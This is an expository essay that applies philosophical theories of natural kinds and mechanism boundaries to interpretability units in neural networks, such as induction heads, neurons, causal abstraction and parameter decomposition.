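A category can predict well for a while by luck. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, takes an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A roulette ball lands on red a hundred times in a row, and an observer who knows the wheel is fair sees the first fifty spins. "All hundred spins land on red" is true and fits every observation, but the observer has no reason to bet on red at the fifty-first spin. The bet would be reasonable only if something were making the ball land on red. Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds is meant to describe what plays this role for gold, horses and diseases.

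### Boyd's account

Boyd (1991) defines a kind by a set of properties that often occur together and by the mechanisms that make them do so. He calls this a homeostatic property cluster, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature steady. No single property has to belong to every member.

De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, takes the example of horses from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Horses typically have four legs, three gaits, a diet of plants and a complex social life because they inherited these traits from other horses. A three-legged horse is still a horse. Millikan calls the resulting world "clumpy". Many animals have four legs and three gaits, and many have two legs and five gaits, but none has two legs and three gaits.

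In 1999 Boyd listed several mechanisms that could keep a species' properties together, including gene exchange within populations, reproductive isolation from other populations, shared selection pressures and limits on how embryos can develop. He intended the account as a middle way between essentialism and conventionalism. Kinds may have blurred edges and imperfect members, but the causes that produce the cluster exist whether or not anyone classifies anything. The account also explains projectibility, since predictions from some members to others succeed when the same causes act on both.

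An early statement of the account, which de Canson quotes, is broader than the version most philosophers discuss. It allows the properties in a cluster to make one another more likely directly, without a separate underlying mechanism.

Boyd also discusses an objection by Ian Hacking, who argued that socially defined groups are not natural kinds because people change their behaviour in response to how others classify them. A neuron does not react to its label, so the objection mostly does not apply to networks. It would apply if developers used the label to train the network further, because the classification would then change the neuron.

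Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) object that the groups used in successful science often don't match Boyd's clusters. Scientists classify for many purposes, and Ereshefsky and Reydon think a theory of kinds should allow for that variety.

### Stability without a mechanism

Slater accepts Boyd's clusters but argues that mechanisms are neither enough to make a kind nor necessary for one.

A mechanism alone is not enough to explain stability, because it can fail. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature only while it has power. If the wiring is unreliable, the presence of a thermostat does not explain why the room stayed warm all week. A robot could switch the thermostat back on, but then the robot's reliability would need explaining too.

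This account also leads to a regress, which Slater credits to Carl Craver. If liver cells in two people belong to one kind because mechanisms of the same kind maintain them, we need to know what makes those mechanisms the same kind. If the answer is another mechanism, the same question applies to it.

To show that mechanisms are unnecessary, Slater discusses two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, that look almost identical but do not interbreed. Biologists can reasonably treat the whole genus as a kind, but interbreeding cannot be keeping the two species alike. They remain similar because they share a history and little has happened to make them differ. Slater borrows Francis Crick's phrase "frozen accidents" for similarities that last because nothing disturbs them.

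On this view, a cluster supports prediction because it is stable, whatever the reason for its stability. Slater distinguishes two kinds of stability. In instance stability, a thing that has the properties tends to keep them. In cliquish stability, a thing that has some of the properties probably has the rest at the same time. Suppose that five people go everywhere together. Anyone who sees three of them at the mall can expect to find the other two there, even if the group leaves five minutes later. Slater requires cliquish stability for kinds because it makes inference from one property to another possible. The link between the properties must also be robust, meaning that it would still hold if circumstances were somewhat different. The required probability of the inference can vary between sciences.

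Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks". On this "simple causal theory", a kind has a core property that causes its other properties, whether or not it does so through a mechanism. Gold's atomic number would qualify as a core property, although it is a fact about an atom's parts and not a process.

### A current defence of the mechanism

De Canson argues that mechanisms are worth keeping, at least for diseases. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that do more damage. The resulting scarring disrupts nerve signals. This process explains why a patient may lose vision, why lesions appear on a brain scan, why drugs that dampen the immune system often help and why disability tends to increase. Two patients have the same disease if the same mechanism underlies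 their conditions.

Critics object that many kinds have no mechanism. De Canson replies that diseases do, and addresses the apparent exceptions. A slightly low iron level without symptoms is not a disease, but iron-deficiency anaemia is, and its mechanism is that a shortage of iron reduces the haemoglobin in the blood, so less oxygen reaches the tissues. A broken bone is a state and not a process, but doctors do not ordinarily call a fracture a disease. This reply relies on medical usage, which already separates diseases from injuries. Interpretability researchers have no such settled usage for "unit", so they cannot set aside awkward cases in the same way.

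The other standard objection, also from Craver, is that a mechanism's boundaries and the level of detail in its description depend on the interests of the person describing it. De Canson leaves the question of boundaries to an existing literature on which components contribute to a mechanism. On the level of detail, de Canson accepts that relapsing and steadily progressive multiple sclerosis can count as one disease or two, since doctors switch between these descriptions. But interests do not make every grouping acceptable, because no mechanism is common to multiple sclerosis and heart disease alone.

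### The properties of a unit

Boyd, Slater and Khalidi did not write about the insides of trained networks, so applying their accounts to one takes some extrapolation. The first step is to choose properties that researchers can measure separately. For a neuron, an attention head or a latent, these could include:

- the inputs that activate it
- the direction that it adds to the residual stream
- the earlier parts that drive it and the later parts that use its output
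- the change in the model's behaviour when someone ablates it
- its behaviour after further training

There is some evidence that such properties occur together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether adding that feature to the activations will steer the model's behaviour. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely a short description describes it.

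A cluster of properties is evidence of a natural kind only if the properties could have occurred separately. Some associations are mathematically guaranteed and so don't count. For example, ablating a neuron removes exactly what it was adding, so the immediate effect of ablation follows from the neuron's output direction.

### A cluster or a coincidence

Suppose a researcher tests each of a model's 1,000 attention heads for three properties (all figures here are invented). Forty heads have the attention pattern of an induction head ("pattern"), 100 raise the probability of whatever token they attend to ("copying"), and 50 stop working when the researcher ablates certain heads in earlier layers ("dependence").

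If the properties were independent, the expected number of heads with all three would be 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.2. The researcher finds 27. But suppose all the heads with any of these properties lie in the middle layers, which contain 200 heads. A fairer comparison then uses only those 200, because heads in the same layers may resemble one another for uninteresting reasons. Of the 200, 20% have the pattern, 50% copy and 25% show the dependence, so the expected number with all three rises to 5.

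| Properties (invented figures) | Heads observed | Expected by chance among all 1,000 heads | Expected by chance among the 200 middle-layer heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern and copying | 30 | 4 | 20 |
| Pattern and dependence | 32 | 2 | 10 |
| Copying and dependence | 29 | 5 | 25 |
| All of them | 27 | 0.2 | 5 |

The link between copying and dependence almost disappears in the fairer comparison, with 29 heads against 25, but the full cluster remains. To estimate how often chance would give 27 heads all the properties, the researcher can shuffle each property among the 200 heads several thousand times and count the heads that have all of them after each shuffle.

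Testing for Slater's cliquish stability also requires calculating how reliably two of the properties predict the third. Of the 30 heads that have the pattern and copy, 27 (90%) show the dependence, compared with 25% of middle-layer heads in general. Of the 32 that have the pattern and the dependence, 27 (84%) copy, compared with 50% in general. Finding two of the properties is therefore a good reason to expect the third. The researcher should then repeat the measurement on different text, because Slater requires the link to be robust.

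A search through many properties will find false clusters. Thirty properties make 435 pairs. If the researcher accepts any correlation strong enough to occur by chance only one time in twenty, about 22 pairs will pass even if all the properties are unrelated.

### Accurate classification without a kind

Interpretability researchers often show that a classifier can read some property from a network's activations, but this does not necessarily mean that the classifier has found a unit. Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute over whether there are male and female brains. *Because the machine can discriminate*, a study of how machine learning changed that field, reports that the method gave those who believe in two types of brain a tool they regarded as "truly categorical".

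Mind Hacks' *no male and female brain types* (2017) describes two conditions that Daphna Joel and colleagues had earlier set for distinct types. Some brain features must differ between the sexes with little overlap, and each brain must have only the "male" or only the "female" forms of those features. In *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, Ward (2026) argues that both sides of the dispute rely on implausible assumptions about kinds. Ward uses cluster theories instead, but still concludes that male and female brains are not natural kinds, and warns against confusing supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples, with scientific classification.

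An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose two groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 100 measurements, which are independent within each group. A classifier that uses one measurement is right about 56% of the time. But the small differences accumulate, so on the best combination of all 100 measurements the groups differ by 0.3 × √100 = 3 standard deviations, and a classifier that uses this combination is right about 93% of the time.

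The measurements predict one another poorly. A measurement is "high" if it lies on the side more common in the first group. A researcher who knows that one measurement is high can guess another correctly only about 51% of the time, and one who knows 99 of the measurements can guess the hundredth correctly only about 55% of the time. The properties are therefore hardly cliquish, even though the groups are easy to tell apart.

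Chanin and colleagues' linear probe for words beginning with S is supervised in this sense. Its accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the words it picks out, or the network parts it reads from, have anything else in common. Their ablations were better evidence because they linked the S direction to something the network did with it.

Ward thinks unsupervised methods, which look for structure without labels, might help to identify kinds if researchers use them cautiously. Sparse autoencoders are one such method. Mollema (2024) reports in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* that David Watson has defended the stronger claim that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms. One reason for caution is that k-means, a common clustering algorithm, will return five groups if a user asks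 for five, even from points scattered evenly over a square.

### What could hold a cluster together in a frozen network

The mechanisms Boyd describes are ongoing. Gene exchange continues in every generation, and a body keeps correcting its temperature. Once training ends, no comparable process acts on a network's weights, so if someone altered a neuron's output direction by hand, nothing would restore it. That leaves three candidates for the cause that holds a unit's properties together.

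A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and its output weights determine what it adds. Because the same fixed weights apply to every input, the neuron always responds in the same way to the same activation, which gives it perfect instance stability.

The architecture allows a neuron to have any combination of input and output weights. If a researcher swapped the output weights of two neurons, each would still fire as before on a given activation, but would add what the other used to add. So if neurons that detect the first half of a name usually add the second half, something other than the architecture must explain it.

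Fixed weights are also a state, like gold's atomic number or a broken bone. A mechanism in de Canson's sense requires parts that interact, and a network has such mechanisms only while it is processing an input. An attention head that depends on an earlier head is part of one. A single neuron alone is a less obvious case.

**Training pressure.** Training can make input and output weights depend on each other. Take a neuron with one input weight a and one output weight b, and let the input x be positive, so that the neuron adds b·a·x to the output. If the target is y, the error is e = y − b·a·x. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small changes that reduce the squared error:

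change in a = η·e·b·x

change in b = η·e·a·x

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Let x = 1, y = 1 and η = 0.1. If a = 0.5 and b = 0, the error is 1, so a does not change and b rises by 0.05. If both are 0.5, the error is 0.75 and each rises by 0.0375. For a given error, the input weight a changes in proportion to the output weight b, and b changes in proportion to a.

This resembles the option in Boyd's early statement, in which the properties of a cluster favour one another. Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If no later part of the network uses a neuron's output, nothing in the error offsets the shrinkage, and the neuron's weights gradually fade. Training therefore involves something close to homeostasis. When training stops, this process stops too, and the unit's properties persist because nothing disturbs them.

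De Canson's distinction between historical and underlying causes counts against treating training as the mechanism that makes a unit's properties cluster. Smoking causes lung cancer in one person and heart disease in another, and these are different diseases because different processes underlie them. Training is likewise the historical cause of every unit in a network, including units that have nothing in common. Millikan's horses are a better model for training, since their common cause is also historical.

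*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) raises a further problem with selection as a criterion. It describes starting from the view that circuits are "units of selection", which training preserves or eliminates as wholes, but argues that this view assumes we can already tell one circuit from the next, which is the hardest part. It proposes working backwards, by looking for parts that training selects together.

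**Regularities in the data.** Training pressure depends on what the training data contain. In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder merged two features only after the researchers made one depend on the other. The merged cluster reflected this dependence in the data, but it formed in the autoencoder, which was the researchers' instrument.

Testing a cluster on different text can show whether it depends on the data alone. Suppose one neuron fires on quantities and another on the names of foods, and they fire together throughout a collection of recipes. On a chemistry textbook, the first fires without the second. Their correlation came from the recipes rather than the network's weights.

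A regularity in the training data also does not guarantee that a network will form neurons that match it. Cammarata compares InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely, with versions that add ordinary modern improvements to the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the improved versions, which had the same size and training data.

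Slater's account fits a frozen network best, since it requires only that the cluster be stable. Khalidi's fits too if training or the data count as the cause. The strict version of Boyd's account requires a mechanism that is still operating, so it fits a network during training better than one whose training is finished.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are among the best candidates for a kind of unit inside language models, because researchers have measured several of their properties independently. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms", an induction head attends to the earlier "Okafor" and makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next.

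The standard version needs two heads in different layers:

1. An earlier head copies information about each token to the token after it, so the position of "Okafor" now also carries the information "preceded by Ms".
2. At the second "Ms", the induction head's query looks for positions preceded by "Ms".
3. The query matches the key at "Okafor".
4. The head's value and output matrices add a vector that favours "Okafor".

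Olsson et al. (2022) described the cluster in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which rules out ordinary knowledge of language as an explanation, and measuring both the attention pattern and the copying. They then followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared during a short period early in training. At the same time, the loss curve showed a bump and the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

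One of their experiments bears on whether the mechanism defines the kind. A one-layer model cannot form the standard induction head, which depends on a head in an earlier layer. The researchers changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which supplies the missing information. One-layer models then formed induction heads with the same attention pattern and copying behavior but a different mechanism. By de Canson's standard for diseases, the two versions would be two kinds with similar symptoms. By Slater's standard they could be one kind, provided that their properties predict one another equally well.

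Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 language models on tasks where the prompt gives a few worked examples. Performance depended mainly on heads other than induction heads, especially in larger models. These other heads represent the task as a whole. So an important property that the 2022 study attributed to induction heads does not extend to this kind of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many of these other heads began as induction heads and changed during training. This is a problem if members of a kind must remain members, but Slater requires only cliquish stability, which allows a head to lose the properties of an induction head as long as those properties still tend to occur together.

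It is also uncertain whether the members are single heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), another set of informal notes, raises the possibility that induction heads are split across several heads or hidden by superposition. If so, a survey that tests heads one at a time would find several heads with a weak form of the pattern and none that clearly has the whole cluster. The 25 induction heads counted in Pythia-1.4b were identified by their attention pattern alone, so the count does not show how many of them have the other properties.

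### Mixed inputs and a single output

Neurons that respond to unrelated things seem to be poor candidates for a kind. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata explains that superposition would make such a neuron uninformative. If a network with too few neurons combines unrelated things merely because they do not interfere with each other, it could have combined them in many other ways that work almost as well. There would then be no particular reason for cats to be paired with cars, and the pairing would be as accidental as the run of reds. However, Cammarata argues that researchers misread much of the early evidence for such arbitrary groupings.

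The "John" neuron, which adds that name in texts about a password tool and about a Gospel, shows how a mixed set of inputs can have a common explanation. Multiple sclerosis is similar, since damaged vision and bladder trouble seem unrelated until one knows the process that causes both.

Shone and Dunlap rarely found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once, so this neuron is not an isolated case. Some of this consistency comes from the architecture because, as Shone and Dunlap explain, a neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector. That would be true even if its weights were random. The informative result is that the fixed vector usually stands for one concept rather than a blend of two.

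The result is also stronger evidence about outputs than about whole units. Training favors a neuron that adds "John" wherever "John" is the right continuation, which could explain why such different contexts share it. But a cluster in Slater's sense would need a link between inputs and output that let someone who knew the output predict at least part of what activates the neuron. Such a link is plausible for the "John" neuron, because both contexts call for the same name.

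Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output's meaning stays roughly the same across most layers. This is the sort of robustness Slater asks for, since the link between an output vector and its effect survives a change in circumstances. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Neurons may therefore be good members of kinds while the unit that stores a particular fact consists of many neurons.

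The boundary question also arises, on a smaller scale, for the sign of a neuron's activation. In models such as Llama, a neuron with a negative activation adds its fixed vector in the opposite direction. The "John" neuron works only this way, because its gate, a second part of the neuron, is open only when the activation is negative. Another neuron might use each sign for a different job. Cammarata therefore counts each sign as a separate "pole", so that one neuron can be two units, and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, according to inneratom-ai.

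Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes at the same pole. Boyd's account allows a kind to have imperfect members, so this exception does not disqualify the neuron. Whether the two responses belong together depends on why the neuron has both. It may have learned a real association, since Colorado has many tornadoes, or the two responses may share a neuron only because the network has limited space. Tigges and colleagues argue that responses that look unrelated can turn out to share a regularity once we understand the computation they serve.

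## Causal boundaries between units

Looking for clusters of properties doesn't settle whether the neuron for Colorado and tornadoes is one unit or two, because a researcher has to decide which parts to measure first. Philosophers of science have worked on the boundary question in another form, by asking which parts belong to a mechanism. Most answer that a part belongs if it causally affects the other parts, or the behaviour of the whole, in a certain way.

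### Strong ties inside, weak ties outside

Herbert Simon gave an early account of such boundaries in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962). He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start uneven, the cubicles in a room even out within hours, while the rooms take days. For the first few hours, one can predict a cubicle's temperature from its own room alone. Later, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. Someone who knew only the rates of heat flow could therefore work out where the rooms were.

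Simon's systems settle down over time, but a trained network has fixed weights and each input passes through it once, so applying his idea to networks requires another measure of interaction. One option is to compare the damage from ablating two parts together with the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Suppose ablating either neuron A or neuron B alone raises a model's loss by 1, but ablating both raises it by 6. Their interaction is the extra 4. If ablating a third neuron, C, also raises the loss by 1, and ablating A and C together raises it by 2.1, the interaction between A and C is only 0.1. By this measure, A and B belong in one unit and C lies outside it.

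This measure also counts the two attention heads with identical weights as one unit if the rest of the model can compensate for the loss of one copy but not both, because the copies then interact strongly. It counts them as two if their effects add.

The measure does not distinguish between the two small linear networks. For the input (1, 1), removing the first hidden number lowers the first network's output by 3, removing the second lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 5. In the other network, removing the first lowers the output by 6, removing the second raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 5. In each network, the separate effects sum to the joint effect, so the interaction is zero. Both ways of dividing the same computation therefore satisfy near-decomposability, which can distinguish between divisions only where a nonlinearity makes some parts interact.

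### Changing the part and changing the whole

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed an experimental test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. According to his mutual manipulability account, a part belongs if one can change the behaviour of the whole by changing the part, and change the part by changing the behaviour of the whole. If neither is possible, the part does not belong, and if only one is possible, the account gives no verdict.

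Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the test with a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. A touch-sensitive neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism for this because disabling the neuron stops the worm from reversing, and tapping the worm's head makes the neuron fire. Many other cells in the worm meet neither condition.

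The main objection is that nobody can intervene on a whole without touching its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, make it with the example of the mimosa, a plant that moves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in them drops and their tissue collapses. Craver relies on the philosopher James Woodward's definition of an intervention, under which a test of whether X affects Y must change X in a way that reaches Y only through X. The argument then runs as follows:

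1. The plant's movement consists of what its cells do, so it cannot change unless something in the cells changes.
2. Whatever changes the movement, such as a touch, therefore also changes the cells.
3. The movement does not cause the cells' activity, because a whole overlaps with its parts and a cause must be distinct from its effect.
4. The touch therefore reaches the cells by a route that does not go through the movement.
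5. By Woodward's definition, the touch is not an intervention on the movement with respect to the cells.

The same reasoning applies to any mechanism, so the top-down half of Craver's test can never succeed. Baumgartner and Gebharter read the test as a necessary condition as well as a sufficient one, and conclude that no mechanism would then have any parts. Craver and colleagues reply that he offered it only as a sufficient condition. That avoids the absurd conclusion, but if the objection is right, nothing can pass the test.

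One way out, defended by the philosopher Bert Leuridan, is to accept that wholes and parts cause each other. Most philosophers of mechanism reject this because it fills every mechanism with instantaneous causal loops. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead use the problem as evidence. They call an intervention fat-handed when it changes more than its target, and they argue that if a system is both mutually manipulable and subject to fat-handed interventions, the best explanation is that the part helps make up the whole. On this view, the evidence for the boundary is indirect.

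Craver and colleagues instead redescribe the experiments. A tap on the worm's head is an intervention on the first event of a process, and the reversal is its last event. Researchers can ask whether ALML lies on the causal path between them, which takes three experiments:

- Give the usual input while inhibiting the part, and see whether the usual output fails to appear.
- Stimulate the part directly, and see whether the output appears.
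- Give the usual input, and check that the part becomes active as the output appears.

None of these three experiments requires a whole to cause its parts. A part that passes all three is causally between the input and the output, and Craver and colleagues hold that this is what it means to belong to a mechanism. They add that the part's activity must match across the experiments. For example, brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill it, but brushing the head does not. The firing rate that brushing produces is quite different from the rate that kills the neuron, so the two results do not combine into a causal path from brushing to cell death.

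### The same experiments in a network

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex AI systems with the strategies biologists use on organisms. They stress that the working components may be circuits or distributed representations rather than neurons. Craver and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where a mechanism's boundary can cut across the boundaries of the objects we see first. Transmitting a signal between nerve cells, for example, involves more than one cell.

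Interpretability researchers already perform the three experiments. For an induction head, they can ablate the head on text that repeats itself, force it to copy a chosen token, and record its attention while the model predicts correctly. The matching requirement is easier to neglect. Suppose a latent takes values between 0 and 5 on ordinary text, and setting it to 50 completely changes the model's output. The experiment shows what the latent's direction does at that strength, which may be quite unlike what the latent does when the model runs normally.

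Causal betweenness is still a weak guide to boundaries, because it tests candidates someone has already picked. In the linear networks, x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both lie between the input and the output, although they belong to rival ways of dividing the network. Half of an attention head's output vector would also pass the test. So would a working head grouped with an idle neuron, since inhibiting the group stops the output and stimulating it produces the output. Mechanists usually exclude idle members with a separate rule that every component must make a difference.

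### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers using causal abstraction first hypothesize an algorithm for the whole computation, then look for its parts in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule that computes each one from others. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to a set of network parts. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing any of its variables has the same result as making the corresponding change to the matched network parts.

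Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the question is whether both pairs have the same relation. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair match, whether the second pair match, and then whether those two answers agree.

Geiger and colleagues build a small network for this by hand, with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four numbers. Two of them depend on the first pair:

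h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The numbers h₁ and h₂ are both zero if the first pair of inputs match. If the inputs differ, one of the numbers is 1, depending on which input is larger. Two other numbers represent the second pair in the same way, and the later layers give the correct answer. The variable "the first pair match" corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together, and it is true when h₁ = h₂.

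The usual check is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another input, and sees whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, in (1, 0, 1, 1) the first pair differ and the second match, so the answer is "no".

| Activations swapped in | h₁ and h₂ after the swap | Answer the algorithm predicts | Network's answer |
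|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | No | No |
| Both, from (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Both, from (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1 | No | No |
| Only h₁, from (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | No | Yes |

In the last row, swapping h₁ between two inputs that each have a mismatched first pair changes the network's answer. If h₁ alone represented "the first pair match", the swap would change nothing, so the boundary must include h₂ as well. Interchange interventions also largely meet the matching requirement, because each swapped value is one that the part takes on some real input.

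Trained networks are seldom this tidy. Geiger and several colleagues had earlier trained one on the same task and could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons. They found a match after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. The variables corresponded to directions that ran across many neurons, so the boundaries between variables did not follow the boundaries between neurons.

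Allowing rotations raises the question of which other changes of coordinates to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a second system that solves the same task. One of its intermediate values records whether the first pair match, and another already holds the final answer. The system never computes whether the second pair match, but its two values determine this. For example, if the first pair match and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. With a suitable translation, the original algorithm therefore counts as an abstraction of this system. But making the system act as though the first pair differed requires rewriting how it computes its final answer, so no particular place inside it holds that variable.

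In 2025, Sutter and colleagues published a proof that if any translation is allowed, then under mild conditions every network implements every algorithm that produces the same outputs. Roughly, the network must be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and its layers must lose little information. The translations are very complicated, and Sutter and colleagues struggled to find them in practice even though they knew they existed.

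Geiger and colleagues accept this broad sense of "implements" because each translation does give real control over the network, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. An explanation should usually predict what the system will do on untried inputs. A child who has learned the algorithm with shapes and faces should also manage with arrows, if they can tell up from down. A match supports such predictions only if new inputs reach the right internal variable, which is unlikely if the variable exists only through a contrived translation. They think this may be part of the case for linear translations, though they expect the right limits to differ between kinds of system. Causal abstraction thus needs something like projectibility to choose among the boundaries it permits.

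### Four demands on a piece of the weights

Causal abstraction requires someone to guess the algorithm first. Adversarial parameter decomposition, the method that Bushnaq and colleagues used to cut weight matrices into subcomponents, doesn't. It assumes only that a network uses some of its mechanisms and not others on a given input, since without that there would be no separate mechanisms to find. The method imposes four demands on the pieces, which the researchers call components:

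1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. As few of them as possible matter on any one input.
3. Every subset that includes the ones that matter on an input is enough to reproduce the output on that input.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The method requires the subcomponents of a matrix W to add up to W. Without this requirement, it could build a replacement that produces the right outputs by computing them differently from the original network. In practice the sum is not exact, so the method puts the difference in a remainder term, Δ. Training pushes Δ towards zero, and the method always treats Δ as unnecessary to the network.

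To meet the second demand, a separate network gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. Training penalises high values, which favours descriptions that use few subcomponents.

The third demand does most to fix the boundaries. To test it, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a number m and run the model with the altered matrix:

W′ = m₁·U₁·V₁ᵀ + m₂·U₂·V₂ᵀ + … + m_C·U_C·V_Cᵀ + m_Δ·Δ

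Each subcomponent's m can take any value from its g to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. The output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of m values.

An easier test would switch off all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once and check the output. But two subcomponents might cancel, with one adding 4 to some output and the other subtracting 4. Removing both changes nothing, so both would be classed as unimportant. Under the strict test, both are important because removing only one changes the output by 4.

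The easy test would also accept a lookup table. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 2, and someone splits that weight into three components: a weight of 2 that matters only for input 1, another weight of 2 that matters only for input 3, and a weight of −2 that never matters. They add up to 2, and each input needs only one of them. With the other components off, the network gives the right answers, 2 and 6. But if the component for 3 is also on when the input is 1, the output is 4 instead of 2. The strict test therefore rejects the table, while the single component of weight 2 passes. Bushnaq and colleagues use a general version of this example. They add that under the strict test, explanations of different inputs can be combined, because the parts that explain each input can be switched on together and still reproduce both outputs.

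The researchers cannot test every combination of ablations. In the model they studied, nearly 9,800 of the subcomponents in use are unimportant at a typical token, and the number of ways to switch those on or off has almost 3,000 digits. Their previous method tried random combinations, which can easily miss the few that damage the output most. The 2026 method instead adjusts the values of m step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then has to find subcomponents that keep the output accurate even under those values.

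The fourth demand is needed because the whole network, treated as one component, would pass a test of the third. Each subcomponent is already a very simple matrix, but some still seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative, like the neurons whose two poles Cammarata counts separately. The researchers added a penalty on how often a subcomponent matters, which encourages these computations to split into separate subcomponents. They say they lack a principled measure of simplicity.

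### What the decomposition found

The 67-million-parameter model has four layers with six attention heads each. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 of its matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters, leaving out only those that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were in use, and an average of 205 of these (about 2%) mattered at any one token.

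Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance at each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore loses much of the model's ability. It also satisfies the third demand only in part. The divergence between the original and altered outputs, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search for harmful ablations and 25.3 after 160 steps. Removing some combinations of subcomponents judged unimportant therefore changes the output drastically.

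Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. A thorough enough search can find ablations that combine tiny amounts of noise from many inactive parts into a significant effect, and requiring robustness to all of them would rule out short descriptions that are nearly always right. They treat how much robustness is enough as a practical question about which ablations people will want to perform. The boundaries of these units therefore depend partly on how demanding those ablations are.

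One attention head in the second layer mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers would usually call it a "previous token head". But the decomposition assigns this behaviour mainly to one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, which both have substantial weights in several heads. When the researchers ablated various query subcomponents one at a time, only ablating this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated such attention in every head that had shown much of it. The spread of weights across heads would be weak evidence by itself, but the ablations show that the computation crosses the boundaries between heads.

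Each subcomponent lies within a single weight matrix, so a query subcomponent and the key subcomponent it works with are separate pieces, even though a mechanism often needs several. The researchers developed a way to group subcomponents that matter on the same tokens, but rarely used it. It would probably fail to group the query and key subcomponents of an induction head, which act at different places in the text. The decomposition therefore gives small pieces with fairly well-tested boundaries, but leaves open where a larger mechanism ends.

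### Comparison with transcoders, and a second run

The main alternatives to subcomponents are transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer of neurons using only a few active latents at a time. When they trained each method in its usual way, Bushnaq and colleagues found that subcomponents reproduced the model's behaviour better than transcoders with the same number of active pieces. This setup gave subcomponents an advantage, because they are trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained on each layer's activations.

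The subcomponents lost their lead when the team also trained transcoders on the final output. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the subcomponents. But they had learned from the original model's activations, and transcoders trained this way raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each received the slightly wrong activations that earlier transcoders produced. The subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under every arrangement. This stability matters more for the boundary question than the lost lead, because a part of the network should do the same job whether or not its neighbours have been replaced.

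The researchers also repeated the decomposition from a different random start. They matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in the other run and measured the cosine similarity between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages were 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read from and 0.48 for those they write to. Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13, so the two runs' results were far more similar than chance would produce, but the runs did not find the same set of units. Transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower, at 0.35 to 0.44, and those trained in the usual way scored higher, at 0.61 to 0.81.

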